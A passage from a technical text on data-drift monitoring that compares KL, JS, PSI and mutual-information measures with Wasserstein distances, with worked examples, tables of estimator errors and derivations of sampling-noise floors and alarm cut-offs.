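Each pass goes through all n² entries. Nguyen quotes a bound of n²/ε total operations for an error of ε, while *Log-Averaged Mirror Prox for Fast, Large-Scale Optimal Transport in Linear Space* (2025) cites a proven bound that grows with n²/ε². Under the second bound, halving the error takes four times as many operations. The passes suit graphics processors because the rows can be rescaled in parallel, but *cuRegOT* (2026) notes that the algorithm can converge slowly on difficult problems.

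Memory can also be a limit, because with 70,000 points on each side the table has 4.9 billion entries. *FlashSinkhorn* (2026) cites a finding that repeated evaluation at about this scale can be impractical, and reduces memory traffic by processing the entries in a stream instead of storing them. This problem affects monitors because a permutation test with 199 reshuffles needs 200 evaluations for every window.

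The entropy term also biases the result. Suppose both samples consist of the points 0 and 1. Nothing needs to move, but with λ = 0.5 the Sinkhorn plan still swaps 12% of the mass, giving a transport cost of 0.12. A smaller λ reduces this bias but usually needs more passes. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for the bias by taking the regularised cost from P to Q and subtracting half the cost from P to itself and half the cost from Q to itself. The result is zero for identical samples.

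### The ground metric decides what counts as far

Every version of the Wasserstein distance depends on a ground metric, which defines how far apart two data points are. Suppose that customers in operation are 10 years older than in training and earn 100 dollars more, with nothing else changed. With Euclidean distance as the ground metric, W2 is √(10² + 100²) = 100.5, nearly all of it from income. Recording income in thousands of dollars changes W2 to 10.0, nearly all of it from age. The change of units doesn't affect the KL or JS divergence.

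*Fast distance computation of multivariate distributions via nonparanormal transport* (2026) warns that features with large scales can also mask differences in correlation. It rescales each feature using the median and the typical deviation from the median in the pooled data. A monitor can instead compute its scaling constants from the reference sample alone, so they stay the same for every window.

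A monitor must not standardise the two samples separately. In the running example, that would turn both distributions into N(0,1) and reduce the distance to zero. The mistake is easy to make because many data pipelines standardise each batch as it arrives. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) includes among its comparison methods one that scales the two datasets this way, so they have equal means and standard deviations before the analysis begins.

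Categories have no natural distance between them. The usual encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, which puts any two different categories √2 apart, so an online application is as far from a branch application as from a phone application. *Transformers for Tabular Data* (2025) states that such distances are not comparable with distances on continuous features, and that a Wasserstein distance carries little information if its ground metric is not meaningful. In the extreme case where the metric puts any two different points 1 apart, W1 equals the total variation, which is 0.20 in the running example because 80% of the mass can stay in place.

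For images and text, engineers usually measure distance between embeddings, so the ground metric depends on the choice of network. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring data quality in medical AI, cautions that FID values from different implementations or network layers may be incompatible, and that no value is good or bad in itself. *Glauber Generative Model* (2024) recounts findings that the FID was more sensitive to a small microphone than to the face in one image of a person, and that the score also depends on the filter used to shrink images before they enter the network. A monitor could therefore report a shift after a software update that changed only the resizing.

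Unlike the mutual information with the source label, a Wasserstein distance can grow when a network turns inputs into embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies W1 and W2 by 10, so distances from two networks are not comparable, even for the same data.

### Changes in correlation

Monitors often avoid these difficulties by computing one distance per feature and reporting the average or the maximum. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of data from the online retailer Trendyol, says that single-feature tests are the most common in practice because they take little computation and are easy to report. But these tests cannot detect a change in how features are related.

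Suppose two features each follow N(0,1) in training and are independent. In operation each still follows N(0,1), but their correlation is 0.8. Both single-feature distances are zero, and so is any average of them. The Gaussian formula gives a joint W2 of 0.65, again more than in the running example. The sliced distance is also above zero, because the standard deviation along the diagonal between the two features has risen from 1 to 1.34.

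*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this blind spot by changing how one variable in a dataset depends on another. For the two variables involved, the JS divergence stayed below the alarm level of 0.1, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, found no significant change. The blind spot comes from looking at one feature at a time, so Wasserstein distances for single features would have it too.

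In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, single-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected none of the shifts in two synthetic datasets, while the same test on projections of the joint data detected all of them. The paper notes that the data included a class column, so the projections may have picked up a change in class proportions instead of a change in dependence. On the Trendyol data, the single-feature tests raised an alarm at every point in the stream, whether or not the researchers had introduced a shift, even after a correction for the number of features.

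## When do the two kinds of measure disagree?

When a bell curve shifts without changing its spread, as in the running example, both kinds of measure grow with the shift. Other changes make them disagree, because information measures depend on how well an observer could tell the two sources apart, while Wasserstein distances depend on how far the probability mass has moved. The table compares the running example with four harder cases: a loss of overlap (two rows), rounding, a few distant points and a change of units.

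| Training data | Operational data | KL(P‖Q), nats | JS, nats | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | N(0.5,1) | 0.125 | 0.030 | 0.5 |
| Uniform on [0,1] | Uniform on [0.1,1.1] | infinite | 0.069 | 0.1 |
| Uniform on [0,1] | Uniform on [10,11] | infinite | 0.693 | 10 |
| N(0,1) | The same values rounded to 0.01 | infinite | 0.693 | 0.0025 |
| N(0,1) | 99% N(0,1), 1% at the value 50 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.5 |
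| N(0,1), times 1.8 | N(0.5,1), times 1.8 | 0.125 | 0.030 | 0.9 |

### Distributions that stop overlapping

Suppose a feature is uniform on [0,1] in training and on [a, a+1] in operation. For any a above 0, some training values never occur in operation, so the KL divergence is infinite whether the shift is 0.001 or 1,000. The JS divergence grows with the shift at first. Both densities are 1 where the ranges overlap, so a value there could equally have come from either source, while a value outside the overlap identifies its source and contributes ln 2. A fraction a of each distribution lies outside the overlap, so the JS divergence is a·ln 2 until a reaches 1. After that it stays at ln 2, while W1, which equals a, keeps growing. *Sliced-Wasserstein Autoencoder* (2018) uses the same example to compare the JS divergence with W1. A monitor based on the JS divergence could not distinguish a sensor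 that has drifted by the width of its old range from one that has drifted a hundred times further.

With several features, the JS divergence can reach its maximum after a tiny shift. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which proposed training image generators with W1, illustrates this with two distributions, one uniform along a vertical segment at x = 0 and the other uniform along an identical segment at x = θ. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) calculates that for any nonzero θ, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions and the JS divergence is ln 2, its maximum, but W1 is |θ|. *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) finds the same jump when a bell curve that lies along a line in the plane rotates slightly. A rotation of one degree raises the JS divergence to its maximum, but W2 is 0.017.

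Ordinary records can behave like this when one column depends exactly on others. Suppose that the total on every training invoice equals price plus tax, and that in operation a new fee adds one cent to every total. Checking the sum shows whether an invoice comes from training or operation, so the JS divergence is ln 2, while W1 is one cent.

A measure that saturates when distributions don't overlap is a particular problem for a system that tries to reduce the distance step by step. *DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy to choose corrections, such as denoising, for corrupted images before a classifier processes them. The policy's reward increases as the images get closer to clean ones. *DC4L* uses a Wasserstein distance because total variation, KL and JS saturate, so a partial correction might not increase the reward. The corrections raised a standard classifier's accuracy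 from 29% to 43% on images with shot noise, but lowered it by about one percentage point on images with snow.

### Rounding

Suppose a software update starts rounding a continuous feature to two decimals. An unrounded value has zero probability of having exactly two decimals, so anyone who sees all the digits can tell whether a point comes from the training data or the operational data. The JS divergence is therefore at its maximum, 23 times its value in the running example. But rounding moves values by 0.0025 on average, and never by more than 0.005, so W1 is 200 times smaller than in the running example.

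*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives a classical version of this case. The distribution of the number of heads in n coin flips, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, approaches a bell curve as n grows. The total variation distance between the two is still 1 for every n, because the number of heads is discrete and the bell curve is continuous.

In practice, the reading depends on how much detail the estimator uses. A PSI with ten bins hardly changes, because few values cross the edge of a bin, while a classifier that can examine the last digits could give an estimate close to ln 2. Which reading is more useful depends on what the monitor is for. The rounding is probably harmless to a model whose output varies smoothly with the feature, but it shows that someone has changed the data pipeline.

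### A few points far away

Suppose 99% of operational data still follow the training distribution and 1% land at a distance D, far outside the training range. The distant points are easy to identify as operational data, but they are rare, and the other points carry almost no information about their source. The JS divergence is therefore about 0.0035 nats whether D is 10 or 10,000. W1 is about 0.01·D, and W2 is ten times larger. At D = 50, W1 is 0.5, as in the running example, and W2 is 5.

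All these measures average over the whole distribution, which dilutes rare events. If only one point in 10,000 lands at D = 50, the JS divergence falls to 0.000035 nats and W1 to 0.005. Nine out of ten windows of 1,000 points would contain no such point. A monitor can therefore miss rare inputs even if the model fails most dangerously on them.

A small share of the data can add substantially to a Wasserstein distance if it moves far enough. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which a share 1/n of the mass moves a distance n, so W1 is 1 for every n, while the total variation is 1/n. This sensitivity can cause false alarms. If a database codes missing values as −9,999, one such record in 10,000 gives a W1 of about 1, twice the value in the running example.

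Rare points can greatly increase W2 and the KL divergence while barely changing W1 and the JS divergence. Mikulincer (2019), in *Stability of Talagrand's Gaussian transport-entropy inequality via the Föllmer process*, constructs mixtures in which a shrinking share of the data has a growing spread. In one such mixture, one point in 10,000 comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest come from N(0,1). Compared with N(0,1) alone, W1 is about 0.008 and the JS divergence is below 0.00004 nats, but W2 is close to 1. KL(Q‖P) is about 0.5 nats, four times its value in the running example, because N(0,1) has extremely low density near 100.

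### A change of units

If the feature in the running example is a temperature in degrees Celsius, converting both samples to Fahrenheit raises W1 from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the JS divergence at 0.030. Converting only the operational data gives the model wrong numbers, and it raises W1 to 32.9 and the JS divergence almost to its maximum.

Taking logarithms of both samples also leaves information measures unchanged, but it can change which of two shifts is larger under a Wasserstein distance. Suppose the incomes of a tenth of customers have risen from $10,000 to $20,000 in one window, and from $100,000 to $150,000 in another. In dollars, W1 is 1,000 for the first window and 5,000 for the second. With natural logarithms of income, W1 is 0.069 for the first and 0.041 for the second, so the first window now has the larger shift.

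### Inequalities that connect the families

If a feature has a limited range, a small information reading also limits W1. Gibbs and Su prove that W1 is at most the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two possible values, times the total variation. This is because the share of the mass that has to move equals the total variation, and none of it travels further than the diameter. Pinsker's inequality then brings in the KL divergence:

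W1 ≤ diameter × TV ≤ diameter × √(KL/2)

The KL divergence is often infinite, so a version of the bound that uses the JS divergence is more useful. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each source and the mixture M shows that the total variation is at most √(2·JS). If patients' ages lie between 0 and 120 and the JS divergence is 0.005 nats, the total variation is at most 0.1 and W1 is at most 120 × 0.1 = 12 years. The bound is weak for features with a wide range, so a few distant points can produce a large W1 even when the JS divergence is tiny.

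No such bound holds in the other direction, because in the rounding case W1 can be as small as we like while the total variation is 1. Gibbs and Su give an exception for data with finitely many possible values, where the total variation is at most W1 divided by the smallest gap between values. If a feature has a limited range and both samples are rounded to 0.01, a W1 of 0.0025 means the total variation is at most 0.25.

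Talagrand's inequality needs no limit on the range, but it requires the training distribution P to be a standard bell curve:

W2² ≤ 2 KL(Q‖P)

The running example meets it with equality, since 0.5² = 2 × 0.125. The proof in Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, shows why. Let T(x) be the destination of x under sorted matching, and T′ its slope. Then

KL(Q‖P) = E[ ½(T(x) − x)² ] + E[ T′(x) − 1 − ln T′(x) ]

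where the averages are over P. The first term is half of W2². The second is never negative, and it measures how much the plan stretches or squeezes the distribution. A pure shift has a slope of 1 everywhere, which makes this term zero, and Mikulincer notes that shifts are the only cases of equality. If the standard deviation doubles instead, the terms are 0.50 and 0.31, which add up to the KL divergence of 0.81 nats.

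The inequality can fail badly for other training distributions. Suppose a feature is 0 in 99% of the training data and D in the remaining 1%, and the share at D rises to 2% in operation. KL(Q‖P) is 0.004 nats for every D, but W2 is 0.1·D, which grows without limit as D increases.

Adding noise to both samples allows a bound in the opposite direction. Two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres x and y have a KL divergence of (x − y)²/(2σ²). Altschuler and Chewi (2023), in *Shifted Composition I*, use the convexity of such divergences to extend bounds for pairs of points to whole distributions. If independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ is added to every point, the KL divergence between the noisy distributions is at most W2²/(2σ²). *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) lists a similar bound on total variation in terms of W1.

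In the rounding case, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the KL divergence from infinity to at most 0.0004 nats. In the running example, the same noise only reduces it from 0.125 to 0.124. An engineer can therefore add noise to make an information measure insensitive to shifts below a chosen size, but that size depends on the feature's units, so the measure then depends on them too. *GAIT* (2019) instead builds a measure of similarity between points into the divergence. For the parallel lines, the average log ratio then becomes θ² rather than infinity.

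### Wasserstein dependency measures

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replace the KL divergence with W1:

I_W(x; y) = W1( p(x, y), p(x) p(y) )

The two kinds of measure can disagree as objectives for training networks to represent images without labels. A network can maximise mutual information by picking up a few small details that distinguish one image from another and ignoring the rest. Small differences count for little in W1, so a network trained with it has to represent more of the image.

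Ozair and colleagues tested this on pairs of images of handwritten characters, where each character in the second image was the letter after its counterpart in the first. With 50,000 training pairs, a standard method based on mutual information learned nearly perfect representations of one or two characters. It deteriorated sharply with three characters, which had 137,280 possible combinations. A version with a Wasserstein-style constraint did better throughout and declined more gradually. Its advantage was smaller on halves of face photographs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.85 for one type of network and 0.87 against 0.82 for another.

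These results support the Lipschitz constraint more than the measure itself, because Ozair and colleagues trained a hybrid of the two objectives. Their method enforced the constraint only approximately, which they believe explains part of the remaining decline. They also had to choose a ground metric in advance, although finding a good way to compare images is often the purpose of learning a representation.

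For monitoring, the relevant variables are the data point and its source label T. *Measures of Dependence based on Wasserstein distances* (Catalano and Lavenant, 2026) surveys this kind of measure and describes a variant that does not require a distance between the labels "training" and "operation". The variant averages the Wasserstein distance from each source to the mixture, just as the JS divergence averages the KL divergence. With equal shares and W1, the distance from each source to the mixture is exactly half of W1(P, Q), so the average is 0.25 in the running example. Without further changes, this measure therefore gives a monitor no information beyond W1.

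Catalano and Lavenant also describe a normalised index, which divides the result by the average distance between two random points from the mixture. In the running example this distance is 1.16, so the index is 0.21. The index lies between 0 and 1, does not depend on the units, and is only about 0.001 in the rounding case. But taking logarithms of the data changes it, and a few distant points can dominate it. If 1% of operational data land at distance D, the index approaches 0.5 as D grows, even though the other 99% have not changed.

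The index can also fail when the conditioning variable is continuous. Catalano and Lavenant give the example of two independent variables, each uniform on [0,1]. The true index is 0, but in any finite sample every value of x occurs only once, so x appears to determine y and the sample index is exactly 1. An estimator has to group similar values of x to avoid this. The problem does not arise when a monitor compares training data with operational data, because the source label has only two values, each shared by many points.

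## How much of an information-based reading is sampling noise?

The readings so far for the running example come from exact curves, but a monitor has only two samples. Suppose it takes 100 points from training and 100 from operation, sorts them into ten bins that each hold a tenth of the training distribution, and puts the observed shares into the formula for I(x;T) to get a plug-in estimate. The true value with these bins is 0.029 nats, slightly below the 0.030 without binning. The plug-in estimate averages about 0.052 nats, and it would average about 0.023 even if the data had not changed.

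### Why plug-in estimates are too high

When P = Q, the observed shares still differ a little by chance. Mutual information cannot be negative, so these differences can only raise the reading above zero, and averaging the readings over many windows does not remove this error.

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let the reference sample have n points and the window m, with N = n + m. Let p̂ⱼ and q̂ⱼ be the observed shares of bin j, and πⱼ its true share. For small differences, the plug-in estimate is approximately

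Î ≈ (nm / 2N²) Σ (p̂ⱼ − q̂ⱼ)² / πⱼ

If nothing has changed, the average of (p̂ⱼ − q̂ⱼ)² is πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)(1/n + 1/m), which equals πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)N/(nm). Substituting this leaves Σ(1 − πⱼ)/2N. The shares of the r bins add up to 1, so the sum is r − 1 and

average of Î ≈ (r − 1) / 2N

With ten bins and 200 points in total, the bias is 9/400 = 0.0225 nats. This is the noise floor, the reading to expect when both samples come from the same distribution. With c sources, the bias is (r − 1)(c − 1)/2N, so adding last month's data as a third source would double it if the total number of points stayed the same.

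Ba describes the spread of the readings with Samuel Wilks's 1938 theorem that 2N·Î approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom when the data has not changed. This is the distribution of a sum of r − 1 squared, independent N(0,1) values. In the example, 5% of readings from unchanged data exceed 16.9/400 = 0.042 nats. An alarm at that level would detect the shift to N(0.5,1) in about 64% of windows, whereas the comparison of two averages described earlier would detect it in 94% with the same number of points. The bins can reveal many kinds of change, but they are less sensitive to this one because they spread the evidence over nine comparisons.

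A larger reference sample reduces the bias only up to a point. If each source has a total weight of one half, the bias is (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m)/8. For a window of 100 points, even an unlimited reference sample would only halve the bias, to 0.011 nats.

An analyst can also remove the bias without a formula. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, recommend splitting the data into one, two, three or more equal parts, averaging the estimates for each split, and plotting the averages against the number of parts. Extending the line back to zero parts gives the estimate for unlimited data. In the running example, the whole sample gives 0.052 nats on average and the halves give 0.074, so the line extends back to the true 0.029. If the plot is strongly curved, the estimate is unreliable. Even with the bias removed, a single reading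 in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.02 nats.

### Why fixed cut-offs for the PSI cannot suit every sample size

For small shifts the PSI is about eight times the JS divergence, and so is its noise. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that banks were using the cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 without reference to any error rates. Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo then derived the distribution of the PSI when nothing has changed:

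PSI ~ (1/n + 1/m) · χ²(r − 1)

This law depends only on the two sample sizes and the number of bins, not on the true bin shares. The table applies it to ten bins.

| Points on each side | Average PSI with no change | Level that 5% of readings exceed | Readings above 0.1 | Readings above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.338 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 1.8% | almost none |
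| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | almost none | almost none |

With 100 points on each side, the usual rule of thumb would report a change in most windows of unchanged data. With 1,000 points, it can miss real changes. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, half that of the running example, has a PSI of about 0.06. The conventional cut-off of 0.1 would detect it in about 17% of windows, and the calibrated cut-off of 0.034 in about 99%. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) argues that fixed PSI cut-offs likewise lead banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

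In very large samples, calibration can flag changes that few analysts would care about. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose customers were 50% men when it developed its model and 50.5% men at review, with 100,000 customers each time. Treating the original shares as exact, they get a p-value of 0.15% from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The PSI is only 0.0001, but multiplying it by 100,000 gives a chi-square value of 10, which unchanged data would exceed about 0.16% of the time.

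A bank can therefore first decide how large a true shift it will tolerate, then raise an alarm only when the reading is too high for a shift of that size. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* does this with a measure based on the non-central chi-square distribution, which describes the readings when there is a real shift. Applying the same idea to the PSI, with ten bins and a tolerated value of 0.1, gives an alarm level of about 0.17 with 1,000 points in each sample and about 0.12 with 10,000. As the samples grow, the alarm level falls towards the tolerated value, not zero.

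The law also depends on whether the reference shares are exact or come from a sample. If they are exact, the factor is 1/m instead of 1/n + 1/m. Ba warns that using 1/m when both sides are samples of the same size raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31% with five categories.

The online marketplace eBay makes the opposite choice, treating a reference it knows exactly as if it were a sample. Its experiments should divide users evenly among 100 groups, so the reference shares are known. In the main tests of *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assumed a sample as large as the data, which doubles the alarm level. This probably explains why they had no false alarms in 306 sound experiments, while an ordinary chi-square test raised 31. They still caught 32 of the 33 faults they added to real data, because even the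 smallest experiments had half a million users. For its own platform, eBay settled on an assumed sample twice as large as the data, which raises the level by only half. In the same tests, this version caught all 33 faults and raised no false alarms.

### A test on unchanged data

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often a fixed cut-off raises false alarms. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same set of about 30,000 census records with 14 features, so there was no drift, and computed the PSI with ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2. The table compares the average number of alarm days over five runs with two predictions from the chi-square law, which treat the features as independent.

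| Batch size | Alarm days in 30, Singh | Predicted: any of 14 features, reference of 30,000 | Predicted: any of 7 features, reference as small as the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 6.8 | 28.5 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.004 | 3.6 |

The overall pattern matches the law, with constant alarms in small batches and almost none in large ones. But the details depend on how the study combined 14 PSI values into one daily alarm, which Singh does not state. At a batch size of 100, averaging them would cause almost no false alarms, and watching a single feature would cause about one every two months. Singh observed 29 alarm days, but even for the rule most prone to alarms, which reacts when any feature exceeds 0.2, the law predicts only 6.8, or at most 7.7 under any dependence between the features.

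Sparse bins may account for part of the gap. According to Ba, the usual condition for the chi-square law is at least five expected points per bin in each sample. With ten equally full bins, a batch of 50 just meets this condition. A batch of 100 meets it comfortably, and its average PSI should be only about 5% above the law's value. But several census features are categorical, and others have many tied values, so their bins cannot all be equally full. A bin with 4% of the reference data will be empty in 13% of batches of 50 and 1.7% of batches of 100. Software often replaces the zero with a small constant to keep the PSI finite. If that constant is 0.0001, the empty bin alone adds 0.24 to the PSI and sets off the alarm.

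The reference sample may also have been smaller than the full dataset. The last column of the table assumes a reference no larger than the batch and only seven features, and it is much closer to the observed counts. The study describes a fixed training reference and 14 features, but its significance level gives some reason to doubt that description. A Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, and the study's corrected level of about 0.007 is 0.05 divided by 7 rather than 14.

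The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results are puzzling too. An uncorrected test of even one continuous feature at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh reports at most 0.4. The reported figures are also the same with and without the correction. The experiment confirms that small batches cause false alarms, but its exact counts are a poor guide to how many false alarms other monitors will raise.

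Singh's advice to use the PSI only with batches of more than about 200 points is also specific to these settings. For one feature, a cut-off of 0.2 and a very large reference sample, the chi-square distribution gives a false alarm rate of 5% at a batch size of 85 points with ten bins and 151 points with twenty.

When bins are sparse, simulation can replace the chi-square law. Du Pisanie and colleagues set out a procedure for an exact reference:

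1. Draw m points at random according to the reference shares.
2. Compute the PSI between these points and the reference.
3. Repeat this many times and sort the results.
4. Use the value that 5% of the results exceed as the cut-off.

The simulation has to treat empty bins the same way the monitor does. If the reference is a small sample, the permutation test described earlier is safer because it includes sampling noise from both the reference and the operational data.

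### No certificate above ln N

More data reduces the bias of a binned estimate, but a large KL divergence can depend on values so rare under Q that no realistic sample contains them.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that computes a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) from N points drawn from Q. The bound must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever P and Q are. They prove that such a bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if the method knows P exactly. The proof compares Q with a distribution that is almost impossible to tell apart from it:

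1. Let Q* be a mixture that follows Q with probability 1 − 1/N and P with probability 1/N. The density of Q* is at least 1/N times that of P everywhere, so the log ratio of P to Q* never exceeds ln N, and neither does KL(P‖Q*).
2. Draw N points from Q*. The probability that none of them comes from P is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 for N ≥ 2. In that case the sample is exactly like one from Q.
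3. The method has to be correct for Q* too, so on samples from Q* it may give a bound above ln N with probability at most δ.
4. If it gave a bound above ln N on more than a fraction 4δ of samples from Q, it would do so on more than ¼ × 4δ = δ of samples from Q*, which contradicts step 3.

If the feature in the running example shifted by 8 standard deviations instead of 0.5, the KL divergence would be 32 nats. Without further assumptions, an engineer with a window of 1,000 points could not certify more than ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, and certifying 32 would take about 80 trillion points. An engineer who assumes that both distributions are bell curves with unit variance can estimate the divergence accurately from the sample averages, but the information about the tails then comes from that assumption.

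The theorem contradicted an earlier guarantee for MINE, a method that trains a neural network to estimate mutual information. MINE searches for a function f that maximises

E_P[f(x)] − ln E_Q[e^f(x)]

which is a lower bound on KL(P‖Q). The second average contains an exponential, so a few extremely rare points can dominate it. The original paper on MINE stated that the number of samples it needs grows only moderately. McAllester and Stratos traced this to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of bounded quantities. The proof had used the range of f where it needed the range of its exponential, which can be vastly larger.

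Mutual information between inputs and outputs, I(x;y), is also a KL divergence, and for images or text it can be many nats. McAllester and Stratos prove a limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats on lower bounds estimated from N samples with 99% confidence, which is 18.8 nats for 1,000 samples. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a simple example. If x is uniform on [0,1] and y is the index of whichever of k equal segments contains x, the mutual information is ln k, and it takes at least k samples to see every segment.

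The ln N limit does not constrain the information between an input and its source label T, because that information cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and ln N is already larger with three points. The mixture from the proof, Q*, also barely affects it. If P and Q do not overlap, replacing Q with Q* for N = 1,000 lowers the KL divergence from infinity to 6.9 nats, but lowers the JS divergence only from 0.693 to 0.689. Rare points contribute little to the JS divergence, so missing them in a sample has little effect on the estimate.

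A monitor can therefore certify a shift without assuming anything about its shape. Keeping a classifier's probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 does little harm in the running example, and it bounds the log loss on each held-out point, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With about 1,200 held-out points, the inequality gives a one-sided margin of 0.03 nats at 95% confidence.

Some general guarantees are less useful because their intervals are so wide. Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, derive intervals that hold for any two variables with finitely many values. For ten bins, two sources and 2,000 points, their basic formula gives a margin of more than 1 nat, which is wider than the whole possible range. Their refined method gives tighter intervals. For two binary variables with a true mutual information of 0.073 nats, it gave an interval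 from 0.037 to 0.109 with 100,000 samples. This excludes zero but is about 15 times as wide as the best possible interval.

### Choosing an estimator

Bins become useless with more than a few features. Five features with ten bins each make 100,000 combinations, so with 2,000 points nearly every point is alone in its bin. The bin then identifies which dataset a point came from, and the plug-in estimate is close to ln 2 whether or not the data has changed.

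Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins by measuring the distance from each point to its k-th closest neighbour, since a short distance indicates high density. Classifier-based estimators, such as MINE, train a network to distinguish pairs (x, y) that belong together from shuffled pairs. Other neural estimators model the distributions directly. MINDE, for example, uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators.

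Foresti and colleagues compared all three kinds on data with known mutual information and found that none was best overall. In one test they paired images from the CIFAR-10 collection by class and represented each image by a 16-dimensional embedding. The table shows each method's error in nats. KSG and WKL are nearest-neighbour methods, and InfoNCE uses a classifier to pick the true partner of x from a batch of candidates.

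| Estimator | True value 0 | True value 0.5 | True value 1.0 | True value 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| MINDE, joint version | 4.06 | 4.10 | 4.14 | 6.50 |

The column for a true value of zero matters most for monitoring. The better version of MINDE has an error of 0.07 nats there, more than twice the JS divergence in the running example, so it could indicate a substantial shift when the data hasn't changed. WKL's errors equal the true values, which suggests that it returned zero every time and would fail to detect any shift.

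Nearest-neighbour methods needed the least computation and did best with few dimensions and small samples. On 512-dimensional embeddings they did not finish within the time limit, while MINE and InfoNCE had errors of at most 0.05. Classifier-based methods needed a good representation, however. On raw images of handwritten digits, MINE was off by 0.24 nats when the true value was 0.5. On raw CIFAR-10 images these methods failed completely, so it is worth compressing images before estimating mutual information, even with neural estimators.

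More data did not always reduce the error. In tests with two single-number variables and true values up to 10 nats, the average error of InfoNCE fell from about 3 nats with 100 samples to about 1.2 with 1,000, then hardly changed up to 10,000. Much of the remaining error came from the high true values, which classifier-based methods like InfoNCE cannot reach. MINDE can estimate higher values, and in one test with 64 dimensions it recovered about 100 of 128 nats. But it recovered only about 50 when Foresti and colleagues changed the shape of the individual variables without changing the dependence between them. It also tended to overestimate with few samples.

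Abdelaleem and colleagues tested neural estimators on two sets of 500 variables that shared 2.8 nats of information. When each set was generated from ten underlying variables, InfoNCE with the extrapolation described above recovered nearly the exact value from 256 samples. When there were 500 underlying variables, 100,000 samples were not enough. The number of samples a neural estimator needs therefore depends more on the complexity of the underlying structure than on the number of recorded features.

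On a standard set of 40 test problems, the full procedure matched or beat plain InfoNCE and also gave error margins. For two sets of 50 normally distributed variables with a true mutual information of 1.62 nats, plain InfoNCE gave 1.40 and the full procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03. An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.9 nats for a batch of 128, but this limit does not matter for a source label, whose mutual information with the data is at most 0.69 nats.

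To limit overfitting, Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but they report the estimate on the training data from that point. This reduces underestimation when the mutual information is large, but it is risky for a drift monitor. Even if nothing has changed, the training estimate can be above zero because the network has fitted noise. A monitor that has to decide whether there is any shift should therefore use the held-out value.

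## How much of a Wasserstein reading is sampling noise?

The W1 distance between two samples of 100 points each, both drawn from the same bell curve, N(0,1), averages about 0.18. The true distance is zero, but the two sets of sorted values never match exactly, so the measured distance is always above zero. The shift in the running example has a true W1 of 0.5, so noise alone can produce a reading more than a third that large.

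### The noise floor for one feature

A W1 distance estimated from samples is too high on average, whether or not the data has moved. W1 is the largest difference in means that any 1-Lipschitz function has between two distributions. Let f be the function with the largest difference between the true distributions. The difference between f's sample means equals the true W1 on average. But the sample W1 is the maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so it is never smaller than the sample difference for f. It is usually larger, because random variation in the samples gives some other function a larger difference.

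When P = Q, the size of the bias follows from the formula for W1 as the area between two cumulative distribution functions. Let F(t) be the true share of the data below a threshold t. The shares that samples of n and m points show below t differ by chance, with a variance of F(t)(1 − F(t))(1/n + 1/m). The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so

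average W1 ≈ 0.80 · √(1/n + 1/m) · ∫ √( F(t)(1 − F(t)) ) dt

For N(0,1) the integral is 1.61, which gives a noise floor of 1.29·√(1/n + 1/m). The floor is 0.41 with 20 points in each sample, 0.18 with 100 and 0.058 with 1,000. With a window of 100 points, an unlimited reference sample lowers it only to 0.13. The floor is in the feature's units, so it grows with the feature's spread. It also depends on the shape of the distribution. For a uniform feature with a standard deviation of 1, the factor is 1.09 instead of 1.29.

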